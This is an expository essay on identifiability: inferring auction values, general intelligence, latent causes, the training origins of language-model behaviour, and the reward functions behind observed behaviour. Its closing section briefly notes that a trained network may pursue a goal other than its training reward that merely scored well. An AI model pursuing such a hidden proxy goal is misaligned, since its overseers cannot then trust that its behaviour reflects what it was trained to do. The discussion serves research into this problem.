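In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what he bid. A bidder's *value*, which is latent, is the most the object is worth to him. He bids less than his value because he would gain nothing by winning at that price.

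Suppose there are *n* bidders with independent values. Let G(b) be the share of bids below *b*, and g(b) the density of bids at *b*, which is how fast G rises there. A bidder who bids *b* beats all *n* − 1 rivals with probability G(b)^(n−1). If his value is *v*, his expected gain is (v − b) G(b)^(n−1). At the best bid the derivative is zero, so (n − 1) g(b) (v − b) = G(b), and therefore

v = b + G(b) / ((n − 1) g(b)).

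Everything on the right is observable. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First‐price Auctions*, showed that the bids and the number of bidders therefore identify the distribution of values, whatever its shape. This is similar to calculating a dung fly's searching time from its mating time.

If two bidders' bids are uniform between 0 and 0.5, then G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2. This gives v = 2b, so a bid of 0.4 implies a value of 0.8.

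This calculation assumes that a bidder cares only about his average gain. If his satisfaction, or utility, is instead the square root of his gain, he dislikes risk, and a certain gain of 0.25 is worth as much to him as an even chance of gaining 1 or nothing. He chooses *b* to maximise √(v − b) × G(b), which gives v = b + G(b) / (2g(b)), or v = 1.5b. The same bid of 0.4 now implies a value of 0.6.

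Both accounts predict the same frequency for every bid, so no number of two-bidder auctions can tell them apart. They differ in the winner's gain from a bid of 0.4, which is 0.4 if he is indifferent to risk and 0.2 if he has square-root utility. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Risk Aversion in First‐Price Auctions Under Exclusion Restrictions*, proved more generally that observed bids do not identify the model when bidders may be averse to risk.

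A third bidder breaks the tie. Both kinds of bidder bid more when they face more competition, but by different amounts.

| | Indifferent to risk | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| Range of values | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.75 |
| Value behind a bid of 0.4, two bidders | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Highest possible bid, two bidders | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bid as a share of value, three bidders | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Highest possible bid, three bidders | 0.667 | 0.6 |

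The third bidder also rules out the cases in between. Let utility be the gain raised to the power *a*, where 1 means indifference to risk and 0.5 is the square root. With two bidders, v = (1 + a)b, and every *a* between 0 and 1 fits the bids equally well. With three, the highest possible bid is t = (1 + a) / (2 + a), so

a = (2t − 1) / (1 − t).

If *t* is 0.6, *a* has to be 0.5. If *t* were 0.7, *a* would be 1.33, and the bidders would have to enjoy risk.

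The solution depends on an exclusion restriction, which means that the number of bidders may affect how people bid but must not be connected with their values or their attitude to risk. Suppose that better objects attract more bidders, so that the top value in three-bidder auctions is 0.833 rather than 0.75, a rise of one ninth. Bidders with square-root utility would then bid up to 0.8 × 0.833 = 0.667, exactly as if they were indifferent to risk, and an analyst would wrongly infer that they were.

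With poorer data, variation in competition may narrow the possible answers without leaving only one. *Identification in Auctions with Truncated Transaction Prices* (2025) uses incomplete records of sale prices instead of full sets of bids. In one of its settings, varying the number of potential bidders generally leaves a finite set of answers, though enough variation may leave only one.

An economist can still use bids in a two-bidder auction to learn the order of the bidders' values, and a rough range for each, without knowing *a*. For every *a* between 0 and 1, a person who bids 0.4 values the object more than a person who bids 0.3, and his value lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

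### One general ability or many small ones

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman explained this by a single general factor, now usually called *g*, that contributes to every test, along with factors specific to each. A test's correlation with *g* is called its *loading*, and in this model the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. The columns in a table of correlations should therefore be multiples of one another, apart from sampling error. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy and took it as proof of a general factor.

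Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced an excellent hierarchy of correlations with dice. Each "test" score was the total of a set of dice, and two tests correlated because they shared some of them. One test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, so their correlation was 5 / √(20 × 21), or 0.244. Ten tests used 145 dice altogether. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test, and the other 36 each counted towards at most five.

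Thomson and his students threw all 145 dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and applied Spearman's own criterion to the results. A perfect hierarchy scores 1 on this criterion. The dice scored 1.04 on average, and 1.01 on a stricter version. Anyone who did not know how Thomson had produced the scores would have counted them as further evidence for general ability.

The dice example does not show strict observational equivalence, however. Thomson compared its theoretical correlations with those of a similar scheme in which 19 dice counted towards every test. The two sets differed by 0.016 on average, and he estimated that detecting this difference would take more than a thousand subjects. The difficulty is sampling noise, which a large enough sample could overcome.

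His later theory comes closer to equivalence. It supposes that the mind contains a very large number N of small, independent causes, called bonds, and that test *i* draws on each bond with probability p_i. Two tests then share about p_i p_j N bonds, so their expected correlation is

p_i p_j N / √(p_i N × p_j N) = √(p_i p_j).

In the bonds model, two tests that draw on 64 percent and 36 percent of the bonds should correlate at 0.48. A general factor model with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 predicts the same correlation. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) describes the two models as "statistically indistinguishable", although they give very different accounts of how the brain works.

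Tredoux (2025) doubts that the accounts are so different. Any bond can contribute to any test, so he regards the bonds as general ability cut into pieces, and the proportions p_i as Spearman's loadings brought in by assumption. This is a good objection to Thomson's stronger claim that chance alone produces the hierarchy, because the hierarchy depends heavily on the proportions. It doesn't apply to the dice of 1916, none of which counted towards more than half the tests. The two models also differ in substance, since disabling one bond would lower scores only on the tests that draw on it, whereas reducing a single general factor would lower scores on all of them. Psychologists have no way to disable a bond, so it is hard to use this difference to tell the models apart.

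Another rival explanation is mutualism, in which separate abilities help one another to develop, producing positive correlations without a common cause. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* quotes van Bork and colleagues' warning that any data set whose tests all correlate positively will support a general-factor model "whether or not a general factor underlies the data". The same paper cites studies in which a network model of intelligence with no common factor fitted better than two models with one, so the data may count against some versions of *g*.

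Thomson's account does make a distinctive prediction. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, the correlations would disappear if each test measured only one attribute, but such tests seem impossible to build. Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, because he had shown only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish it from overlapping smaller factors.

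### Mixtures that nobody can unmix

Even someone who knows how many hidden causes there are may be unable to recover them. Suppose a program draws pictures of a ball from two independent numbers, its size and its brightness, using an unknown rule that is nonlinear but reversible. A researcher sees only the pictures. Measure both numbers in standard units, so that each follows a normal bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and define

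s = (size + brightness) / √2,

d = (size − brightness) / √2.

These new numbers are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve. A second program could start from *s* and *d*, work out the size and brightness, and draw the same pictures with the same frequencies. You could not tell from the pictures which program had drawn them, however many you saw.

The problem remains even if the numbers do not follow a bell curve, because the drawing rule can be nonlinear. The second program could stretch each number into a bell curve, mix the two and stretch the results back. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that independent hidden factors are not identifiable from nonlinear mixtures without further assumptions. Joshi and colleagues cite this result and a 2019 paper by Francesco Locatello and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion about learning separate factors from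 unlabelled data. A learning program might still happen to find size and brightness, but no one could confirm that from the pictures alone.

Knowing the structure of the mixture can remove the difficulty. Suppose the researcher knows that each observation is a weighted sum of the two numbers and that both numbers are uniform. A plot of the original numbers against each other fills a square, while a plot of *s* against *d* fills a square standing on its corner. When *s* is near its maximum, *d* must be near zero, so *s* and *d* are not independent and the researcher can reject them as the original numbers. A nonlinear rule could bend the tilted square back into an upright one, so this test works only if the mixing is linear.

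### Varying the conditions

A researcher who does not know the structure of the mixture can look for conditions that change the hidden variables. Suppose a second batch of pictures comes from the same program, but the variance of size has risen to 4 while the variance of brightness is still 1. The covariance of *s* and *d* is now (4 − 1) / 2 = 1.5, and each has a variance of 2.5, so their correlation is 0.6. If the researcher has reason to think the real factors are independent in every batch, she can rule out *s* and *d*. Some nonlinear mixtures might still pass this check, and ruling them out takes more batches.

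Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, proved a much more general theorem, in which the hidden variables can also affect one another. It relies on these assumptions:

- The rule that turns hidden variables into observations is smooth, reversible and the same in every environment.
- The hidden variables affect one another without loops, and each is a smooth function of its causes plus normally distributed noise.
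- Causal effects do not cancel out by coincidence and hide a connection.
- The environments change the relationships among the variables in enough different ways.

The last assumption requires at least eight environments when there are two hidden variables and one affects the other. Several variables may change in the same environment, and we don't need to know which ones.

Under these assumptions, the observations determine which variables affect which, but they do not fully determine the variables themselves. Suppose temperature affects humidity and humidity affects nothing else. The theorem lets a researcher recover temperature up to a reversible change of scale, but the variable she recovers as humidity may still contain some temperature. This is because a variable can remain mixed with any of its causes that also directly affects everything the variable affects. Humidity affects nothing,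 so temperature automatically meets that condition.

The theorem also assumes that the researcher knows the exact distribution of observations in each environment. In practice she has to estimate it from finite samples, so noise remains a problem even when the environments make the causes identifiable.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) uses labelled classes in place of environments. In its example, pictures of sharks involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while pictures of turtles involve "shell" and "ocean". Comparing the two classes separates "shell" from "ocean", and separates both from "predator" and "sleek body". It does not separate "predator" from "sleek body", since sharks have both and turtles have neither. A third class of sleek animals that are not predators would help separate them.

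With enough diversity of this kind, the theorem identifies every concept that varies by class, except for its name and a reversible change of scale. It assumes that the concepts are independent within each class, that the process producing the pictures is smooth and reversible, and that the researcher chooses a model with no more links between classes and concepts than necessary. Independence within a class is a strong assumption because, among real sharks for example, the sleekest may also be the best predators.

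This theorem still guarantees part of the answer when only some classes are diverse enough. But no amount of data can separate concepts that always change together. Joshi and colleagues give the example of text in which sentiment and topic always vary jointly. If every cheerful text is about holidays and every gloomy one is about taxes, a method can recover the combination but not sentiment or topic separately.

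### Why interventions help

Waiting for sentiment and topic to vary separately may take a long time, but an experimenter can write a gloomy text about holidays. Intervening can also reveal differences that would otherwise never appear. Joshi and colleagues mention two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

An intervention can distinguish two hypotheses only if it reaches a part where they differ. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (Orujlu, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) compares a machine that computes *x*(*y* + *z*) with one that computes *xy* + *xz*. An experimenter who can set only the three inputs will always get the same output from both. Suppose *x* is 2 and *y* and *z* are both 1, so both machines give 4. If she can also reach inside and change the 2 to a 3 on the connection to one multiplication, the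 first machine gives 3 × 2 = 6. The second gives 3 + 2 = 5, because its other multiplication still uses the original 2.

Orujlu and colleagues worked out which kinds of intervention are sufficient to separate the wiring of a system from what each part does with its inputs. Their theorems assume that the measurements reveal enough and that the interventions cover the relevant range. In simulations of a retina and a gene network, they could not identify the causes when important background conditions were hidden. With targeted interventions, they did recover how individual pathways turned inputs into outputs.

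Intervening may also help an experimenter when passive data would eventually be enough. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) asked language models, mainly GPT-4o, to work out the rules inside three kinds of black box. These were short programs that turned lists into numbers, formal languages that allowed only certain strings of symbols, and equations that ranked bundles of goods. One language, for instance, allowed any number of As followed by the same number of Bs. The strings AB and AABB fit this rule, but they also fit the looser rule "some As, then some Bs". Testing whether the box allows AAB distinguishes the two rules immediately.

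When GPT-4o received only random observations, its performance stopped improving after about ten. Bayesian algorithms designed for each task kept improving up to 100 observations, so the data contained more information than GPT-4o was using, and non-identifiability did not cause the plateau. GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own queries after ten initial observations, and it kept improving as it made more queries.

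To find out why, Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the queries and answers from these sessions, and it did worse than when it had chosen the queries itself. For the Bayesian algorithms, the chosen queries were also not consistently more informative than random ones. Much of the benefit seems to have come from forming a hypothesis, testing it and revising it. In the observation-only condition, 17 of the 20 failures the researchers examined on the programs came from overcomplicated hypotheses, and 16 of the 20 on the equations came from neglecting observations.

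GPT-4o is far behind the best models of late 2026, so the size of the effect may be different now. The experiment still separates two benefits of intervention. Choosing *x* on a single connection produces information that no passive observer of the two machines could get, whereas intervening mostly helped GPT-4o make better use of information that was already available.

### Is structure all that anyone recovers?

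The recovery theorems all leave something undetermined, such as the names of the variables, their scales or some mixing between them. One response is that nobody ever recovers the true hidden variables, only a structure that many sets of variables share. Joshi and colleagues come close to this view when they treat identifiability as a claim about what structure an investigator can reliably recover, "not about what entities exist".

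Suppose someone recovers the size of the ball up to a reversible change of scale. The result might be its diameter, surface area or volume. Each determines the others, and it is hard to see what would make one of them the true variable. Orujlu and colleagues describe a similar freedom inside a network. If one part doubled every number it sent and the receiving part halved it, the network would behave exactly as before. They recommend reporting quantities that stay the same under all such recodings, unless a physical measurement fixes the code.

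Not every ambiguity should be treated this way. The numbers *s* and *d* fit the pictures as well as size and brightness do, but turning up a lamp changes both *s* and *d*, while it changes only brightness and not size. Size and brightness are better variables for someone who can control the lamp, because they correspond to things that can change separately.

Investigators can also recover more than structure when something fixes the scale. Bids are amounts of money, so the values inferred from them are too. If the assumptions about the third bidder hold, an economist can conclude that somebody would have paid up to 0.6, which is a claim about that person, not just about a pattern in the bids.

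The claim that we know only structure also risks having very little content. The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection against Bertrand Russell in 1928. If all we know is that some relations among the hidden things have a certain form, almost any collection with enough members fits that description, because we can always define relations of that form on it. To say more, we need to know something about which relations are involved, such as which variable a lamp changes.

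The same distinction applies to objectives. Measuring a male dung fly's success in eggs per minute or eggs per hour makes no difference to how long he should mate, so there is nothing to discover about which unit is the right one. Maximising success per day and maximising it over many days are different objectives, even though models based on each explained the available data equally well. A male who could save sperm for the next day might do so under one objective but not the other, and biologists could look for conditions in which males have that choice.

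## Explaining language models by what they were trained to do

The developers of a language model choose its training objective, so the premise of Shaping is well established. It is less clear how much of the model's behaviour the objective explains.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, tried to predict how language models behave from how they were trained. They call this the teleological approach, from *telos*, the Greek word for goal. It borrows from adaptationism in biology and from rational analysis in cognitive science, which explains a mental ability by the problem it solves. The psychologist John Anderson described such a problem by the system's goal, its environment and its computational limits. For a language model, McCoy and colleagues replace these with the training task, the training data and the architecture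 (the design of the network). The models they studied had mainly learned to predict the next word of internet text, using a type of network called a transformer.

Traces of the problem a language model was trained to solve may show when people use the model for something else. McCoy and colleagues compare this to human back pain, which biologists partly blame on a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. They don't expect training goals to explain every property of a model, because teleological explanations can be incomplete or misleading in biology too.

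### Why probability should not matter

Much of the evidence comes from shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, A becomes N and B becomes O. Decoding is deterministic, so each coded message has exactly one correct answer, and the same procedure finds it whether the message is an ordinary sentence or nonsense.

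A language model produces its answer by estimating which output is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

Here the input is the coded message, the output is a possible decoding, and P(output) is the probability of that decoding as a piece of text. A perfect decoder would set P(input | output) to zero for every wrong decoding, so P(output) could not affect the answer. But neural networks rarely produce probabilities of exactly zero, so wrong decodings remain possible, and the network is more likely to produce those that read like ordinary sentences.

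One of the test messages said that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, decoded "chanted" as "changed". In rot-13 the two words differ by only one letter, *punagrq* and *punatrq*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives the coded text a probability of 0.99 if the word is "chanted" and 0.002 if it is "changed", but that "changed" is 1,000 times as probable in such a sentence. The odds in favour of "changed" are then (0.002 × 1,000) / 0.99, or about 2 to 1, and the model gets the answer wrong. If the message had said "changed", the 0.99 and 0.002 would be swapped, and the model would get the answer right, with odds of 495,000 to 1 in favour of "changed".

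McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would be more accurate when the correct answer is probable text. They also predicted that models would do better on tasks that are common in the training data, since a model that has seen few examples of a task will estimate P(input | output) badly. They expected rare inputs to cause trouble for a similar reason, but less often, because networks can usually apply a familiar task to new inputs. All three predictions are about which of two cases will be harder for a model, not whether it will fail at either.

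### What the tests found

The team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 on eleven tasks, such as reversing a list, counting words and forming acronyms. Most of the tasks have a simple procedure that works equally well for any words. To vary the probability of a sentence, the team started with real news sentences, replaced some words with unlikely but grammatical ones, then shuffled the result to get the least probable version. These are some of the results for GPT-4.

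| Task | What varied | Accuracy, more probable case | Accuracy, less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Output | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Output | 97% | 53% |
| Moving misplaced articles | Output | 83% | 2% |
| Encoding rot-13 | Input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Task variant | 42% | 23% |

The probability of the input made little difference on most tasks, as the team had predicted. The exception was the task of giving public figures' birthdays. A model can't work out a birthday from a name, so the answer must have been in its training data.

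Task frequency strongly affected performance on the ciphers. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the three most common in a large sample of web text, and fewer than 3 percent with any other shift. Rot-13 might also be easier because applying it twice restores the original text, so encoding and decoding are the same operation, but shifts of 1 and 3 don't have that property. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, though it was also more accurate at 13.

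GPT-4's errors also fit the analysis. When it could not decode a message, it often produced a famous quotation. For example, it turned a sentence about a doctor of humanities into Hamlet's "To be or not to be". A model with almost no information about the answer has to rely on P(output), which is high for well-known lines.

These results are good evidence that the statistics of the training text affect what models do, even on tasks where those statistics should be irrelevant, but weaker evidence about next-word prediction in particular. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks. The Discrimination premise therefore fails here, because the results don't distinguish next-word prediction from other objectives, such as filling in hidden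 words. Distinguishing them would require training similar networks on the same text with different objectives.

### Has the effect shrunk, moved or vanished?

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a hidden chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 some of the same tests. It did much better than the older models, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable sentences to 92 percent for the most probable.

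The effect of task frequency was harder to see. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions, perhaps because both had become easy. When the team made sorting harder by using only words that begin with *i*, o1 was better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more tokens (words or pieces of words) in its chain of thought when forming acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although its accuracy was 99.9 percent with second letters and 100 percent with first letters. On three of the five task types, however, the common and rare versions took about the same number of tokens.

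These results come from models that newer ones have long since surpassed. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the whole set on the leading models of 2026, which would probably get nearly all the original items right, especially if they could run code. A useful rerun would need to use harder items or count tokens as well as correct answers.

Narrower tests suggest that the effect has shrunk and moved to rarer tasks. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) has the best evidence on task frequency, because the researchers controlled it instead of estimating it from web text. They inserted two tasks, comparison and modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock), into the pretraining data at chosen rates, then trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The larger models learned tasks that were too rare for the smaller ones. If this pattern holds at greater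 sizes, a shift of 12 may no longer be too rare to learn well, though some much more obscure task would be.

Cipher results from reasoning models released after o1 are less direct. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes an automatic method for writing better instructions for a model. The method helped most with uncommon shifts, and it also improved weaker reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini on its low setting. This suggests that those models still had more room for improvement on uncommon shifts, possibly because they mishandled letters that wrap from Z back to A. Frequency can affect even copying, which requires only pattern matching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models copy sequences of rare tokens less accurately than sequences of common ones.

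*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) gives mixed evidence for this kind of explanation. It tested models on the results of real policy studies, some of them counterintuitive. Writing out a chain of thought helped much less on the counterintuitive cases, apparently because the first step already favoured the intuitive answer. This looks like a bias towards probable outputs. But a study's citation count made no detectable difference, and models were right only 39 percent of the time about a famous experiment in which day-care centres fined parents for late pickups, even though the training data must have contained many discussions of it.

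All these studies infer the model's prior from its mistakes, but those mistakes also depend on how hard the task is. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) sets up a cleaner test by giving a model random strings of letters and asking which shift produced them. Random strings contain no evidence for any shift, so a stable preference for 13 would have to come from the model itself.

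### When every result fits

McCoy and colleagues conclude from o1 that a complete teleological analysis must consider every kind of optimisation that developers have applied to a system. They are right, because without reinforcement learning, o1's improvement would be unexplained. But each added stage also makes it easier to fit an explanation to whatever result appears. McCoy and colleagues explain o1's higher scores by its training in reasoning, and its remaining sensitivity to probability by its training in next-word prediction. If the sensitivity had disappeared, they could have credited the reasoning training with that too, and if o1 had done no better than GPT-4, they could have said that next-word prediction still dominated.

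Suppose one account of o1 allows a gap of 0 to 100 points between likely and unlikely sentences, and another allows only 40 to 50, with every gap in each range equally probable. The observed gap was 45 points, which is ten times as probable on the narrower account. An explanation that combines two training pressures but leaves their strengths unspecified resembles the wider account. It is compatible with a wide range of results, so observing any one of them adds little support for it.

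The original predictions were riskier, because few people would have expected the probability of a sentence to affect a deterministic task. The team also predicted that inputs would matter less than outputs. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, give an older example. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long, and predicted that the island must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found such a moth more than four decades later.

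Risky predictions about language models can be just as specific. English speakers say "donate money to the library" but avoid "donate the library money". According to the theory of statistical preemption, learners avoid the second wording because they keep hearing the first where the second would have worked. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) tested this by training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on text that changed how often ten verbs appeared in each wording. The researchers tripled the frequency of the conventional wording in one condition and of the unconventional wording in another.

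If a model only tracked frequencies, tripling the conventional uses and tripling the unconventional ones should have equal and opposite effects. With 80 conventional uses and 20 unconventional ones, the odds are 4 to 1. Tripling the conventional uses makes them 12 to 1, and tripling the unconventional ones makes them 4 to 3, so the odds change by a factor of three either way. Preemption predicts that extra conventional uses will have the stronger effect, and they did. The result comes from one small model, but equal and opposite effects would have counted against the theory.

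### Which stage of training was responsible?

Researchers can also leave less room for choice in an explanation by testing which stage of training produced a behaviour. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) does this for cognitive biases, such as systematic errors in decision-making. The researchers took models with different patterns of bias that had been finetuned, meaning trained further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and finetuned each on the data originally used for the other. If a bias stays with the pretrained model, it more likely comes from pretraining, and if it moves with the data, it more likely comes from finetuning. They also repeated the training with different random settings to see how much of the result was due to chance. They attribute the biases mainly to pretraining and less to finetuning.

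The influence of pretraining is easy to underestimate when a later stage visibly improves a model. Reinforcement learning, for instance, makes models much better at mathematics, but *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that it changed the model's predictions most at the first two tokens of an answer. When the researchers supplied a suitable opening token to a model that had gone through no reinforcement learning, they recovered most of the gain in accuracy. In these runs, reinforcement learning seems mostly to have made the model more likely to start in a way that led to reasoning it could already do. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also found that pretraining still mattered after later training. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining were still ahead after finetuning on puzzles.

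A later training stage can still produce a habit that nobody would have expected from next-word prediction. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models began putting goblins and gremlins into their answers. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after that model's launch. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal intended to identify good answers had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, so "Nerdy" responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

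OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that the company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 when OpenAI retired the personality. They rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had the personality but had started training before anyone found the cause. This fits OpenAI's belief that the habit had spread to other training data, but it also means the reward alone doesn't explain where goblins appear. A stricter test would be to train a model from the start without the reward or the text that was filtered out, and see whether it still mentions goblins unusually often.

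### Interpretability creationism

OpenAI could trace the goblins because it had records of the training. Interpretability researchers, who look inside networks to explain how they work, more often study only the finished model. Naomi Saphra criticised this practice in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), arguing that a researcher who ignores how a structure developed can't easily distinguish a useful analysis from a pleasing story. The structure may be a side effect of training that never did anything, which biologists would call a spandrel, or a vestige that was useful early in training but does nothing now, like the human tailbone.

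Experiments on a finished model help, but they don't remove the problem. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra imagines a researcher who switches off one artificial neuron and finds that the model becomes bad at French. The neuron may be responsible for French, or it may interact with so many other parts that switching it off causes various kinds of damage, and the researcher just happened to measure French.

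She draws her closest comparison with biology in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, an essay about a small African bird. Each female prinia lays eggs with her own pattern of speckles and swirls. Early European naturalists took the patterns for camouflage, but Charles Swynnerton suggested that they help a female recognise her own eggs when a cuckoo finch has added one to the nest. The evolutionary history of eggs supports his explanation. Nesting birds have more elaborate eggs on continents where such parasites have existed for longer, and when people introduce host species to islands without parasites, their eggs gradually lose the markings. Someone who examined only the finished egg would have neither piece of evidence.

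### Removing a structure during training

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) applied this reasoning to BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. BERT has parts called attention heads, which give each word in a sentence a set of weights on the other words. Some heads specialise in grammar. When BERT has to fill in "nests", for example, one head may put most of its weight on the adjective "ugly" and another on the verb "builds".

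An earlier study had found that removing the specialised heads from a finished model did more damage than removing other heads, which suggests that the structure matters. But when Chen and colleagues compared 25 separately trained copies of BERT, those with more of the structure were no better at grammar. The team therefore tracked the structure during training. The specialised heads appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, and the model's grammar scores jumped soon afterwards.

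That order could be a coincidence, so the team intervened. They added a term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention to grammatically related words.

A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs. In the grammar test, the model picks the acceptable sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 0.50.

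| Treatment of the structure | Ordinary loss (lower is better) | Grammar test | General language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Penalising the structure throughout training lowered the grammar score. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain this, because rewarding the structure raised the loss even more and left the grammar score unchanged. So the structure seems to help with grammar in particular. It can't be the only thing that helps, since the model without it still scored well above chance.

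Briefly delaying the structure slightly lowered the loss, although this advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think that the structure competes with another useful strategy, which the model learns sooner when the structure is held back. If the penalty lasted too long, the sudden rise in the structure never happened, even after they removed the penalty. They could not have found these effects by experimenting only on the finished model.

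The same method found a probable vestige in image networks. Many neurons respond mainly to one class of image, such as cats. Researchers measure this selectivity by taking a neuron's average response to the class it responds to most, subtracting its average response to the others, and dividing by the sum of the two averages. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. Removing such neurons from the early and middle layers of a fully trained network does less damage than removing neurons at random, even though their selectivity makes them look important.

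Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that class selectivity in these layers rises sharply during the first pass through the training images and then falls. When they penalised selectivity strongly from the start, the network stayed less accurate for as long as the penalty lasted, but it did almost as well as normal when they began the same penalty after one or more passes. So class-selective neurons seem to matter at the start of training and hardly at all by the end.

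Saphra told Quanta that preventing these neurons from developing improves performance, which sounds like the opposite result. The strength of the penalty may explain some of the difference. In the experiments by Ranadive and colleagues, a mild penalty from the start had little effect, and only stronger ones did lasting harm. It's still unclear whether the network needs selective neurons early on or whether any large disturbance at that stage would harm it. Penalising an unrelated property equally strongly at the same stage would help to settle this.

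### What training history can add

Later work has found regularities in how language models develop during training. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes research showing that models first predict words by their overall frequency, then by the preceding word, and then by progressively longer sequences. Ge's *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2026) also reports an early statistical phase, and then a phase in which the model forms more complex internal features.

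Trott and a colleague used training history to study how models distinguish the meanings of a word such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Certain attention heads began to focus on the adjective at about the time the model began to distinguish the meanings. Disabling those heads impaired later versions of the model but had no effect on early ones, which could not yet do the task. The match in timing makes it less likely that the heads are a side effect. But disabling them never removed the ability completely, and larger models had other heads with a similar function.

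Biderman and colleagues want the field to work more like this. They complain that developers usually correct bad behaviour after training without asking why it arose, and they propose three increasingly difficult goals: predicting a model's properties before training ends, intervening when training goes wrong, and designing training that reliably produces the properties people want. Developers can already predict a model's final loss fairly accurately from its size and the computing power they plan to use, but they are much worse at predicting biases or unsafe behaviour. Biderman and colleagues add that someone could predict a result without being able to explain it, for example by fitting a curve to past training runs without knowing what causes the trend.

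In one example from Biderman and colleagues, researchers predicted that a language model would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. In the first experiments, order made no difference, but later experiments with better methods supported the prediction. Biderman and colleagues praise the researchers for improving their methods instead of giving up. Gould and Lewontin would have been more suspicious, because a hypothesis can't be refuted if researchers keep it after every failed test. The later experiments were a real test only if the researchers would have accepted a second negative result.

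A training history can also become a just-so story if someone treats two things that happened to change at the same time as cause and effect. Saphra accepts that causal claims still need experiments, and that some simple claims don't need training history at all. The larger obstacle is that companies rarely release intermediate versions of their models, and outsiders hardly ever get to compare several training runs of a large one. For most models people use, outsiders have only the finished model and its behaviour.

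## Inferring goals from behaviour

Someone who has only a finished system and its behaviour can still ask what goal the behaviour serves. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a search for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, is a search for the reward function behind observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the formal problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and suggested using it to teach machines skills and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

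A reward function inferred from behaviour can be wrong and still help a robot copy an expert well, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Someone who wants to know what the expert cares about needs the correct reward function. For a trained network, this may differ from the reward function used in training, because the network may behave as if it were pursuing a different goal that happened to score well.

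### Many rewards, one behaviour

Ng and Russell already knew that behaviour leaves the reward function ambiguous. The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything, which fits whatever an agent does because all behaviour is then equally good. Early methods avoided this useless answer by choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

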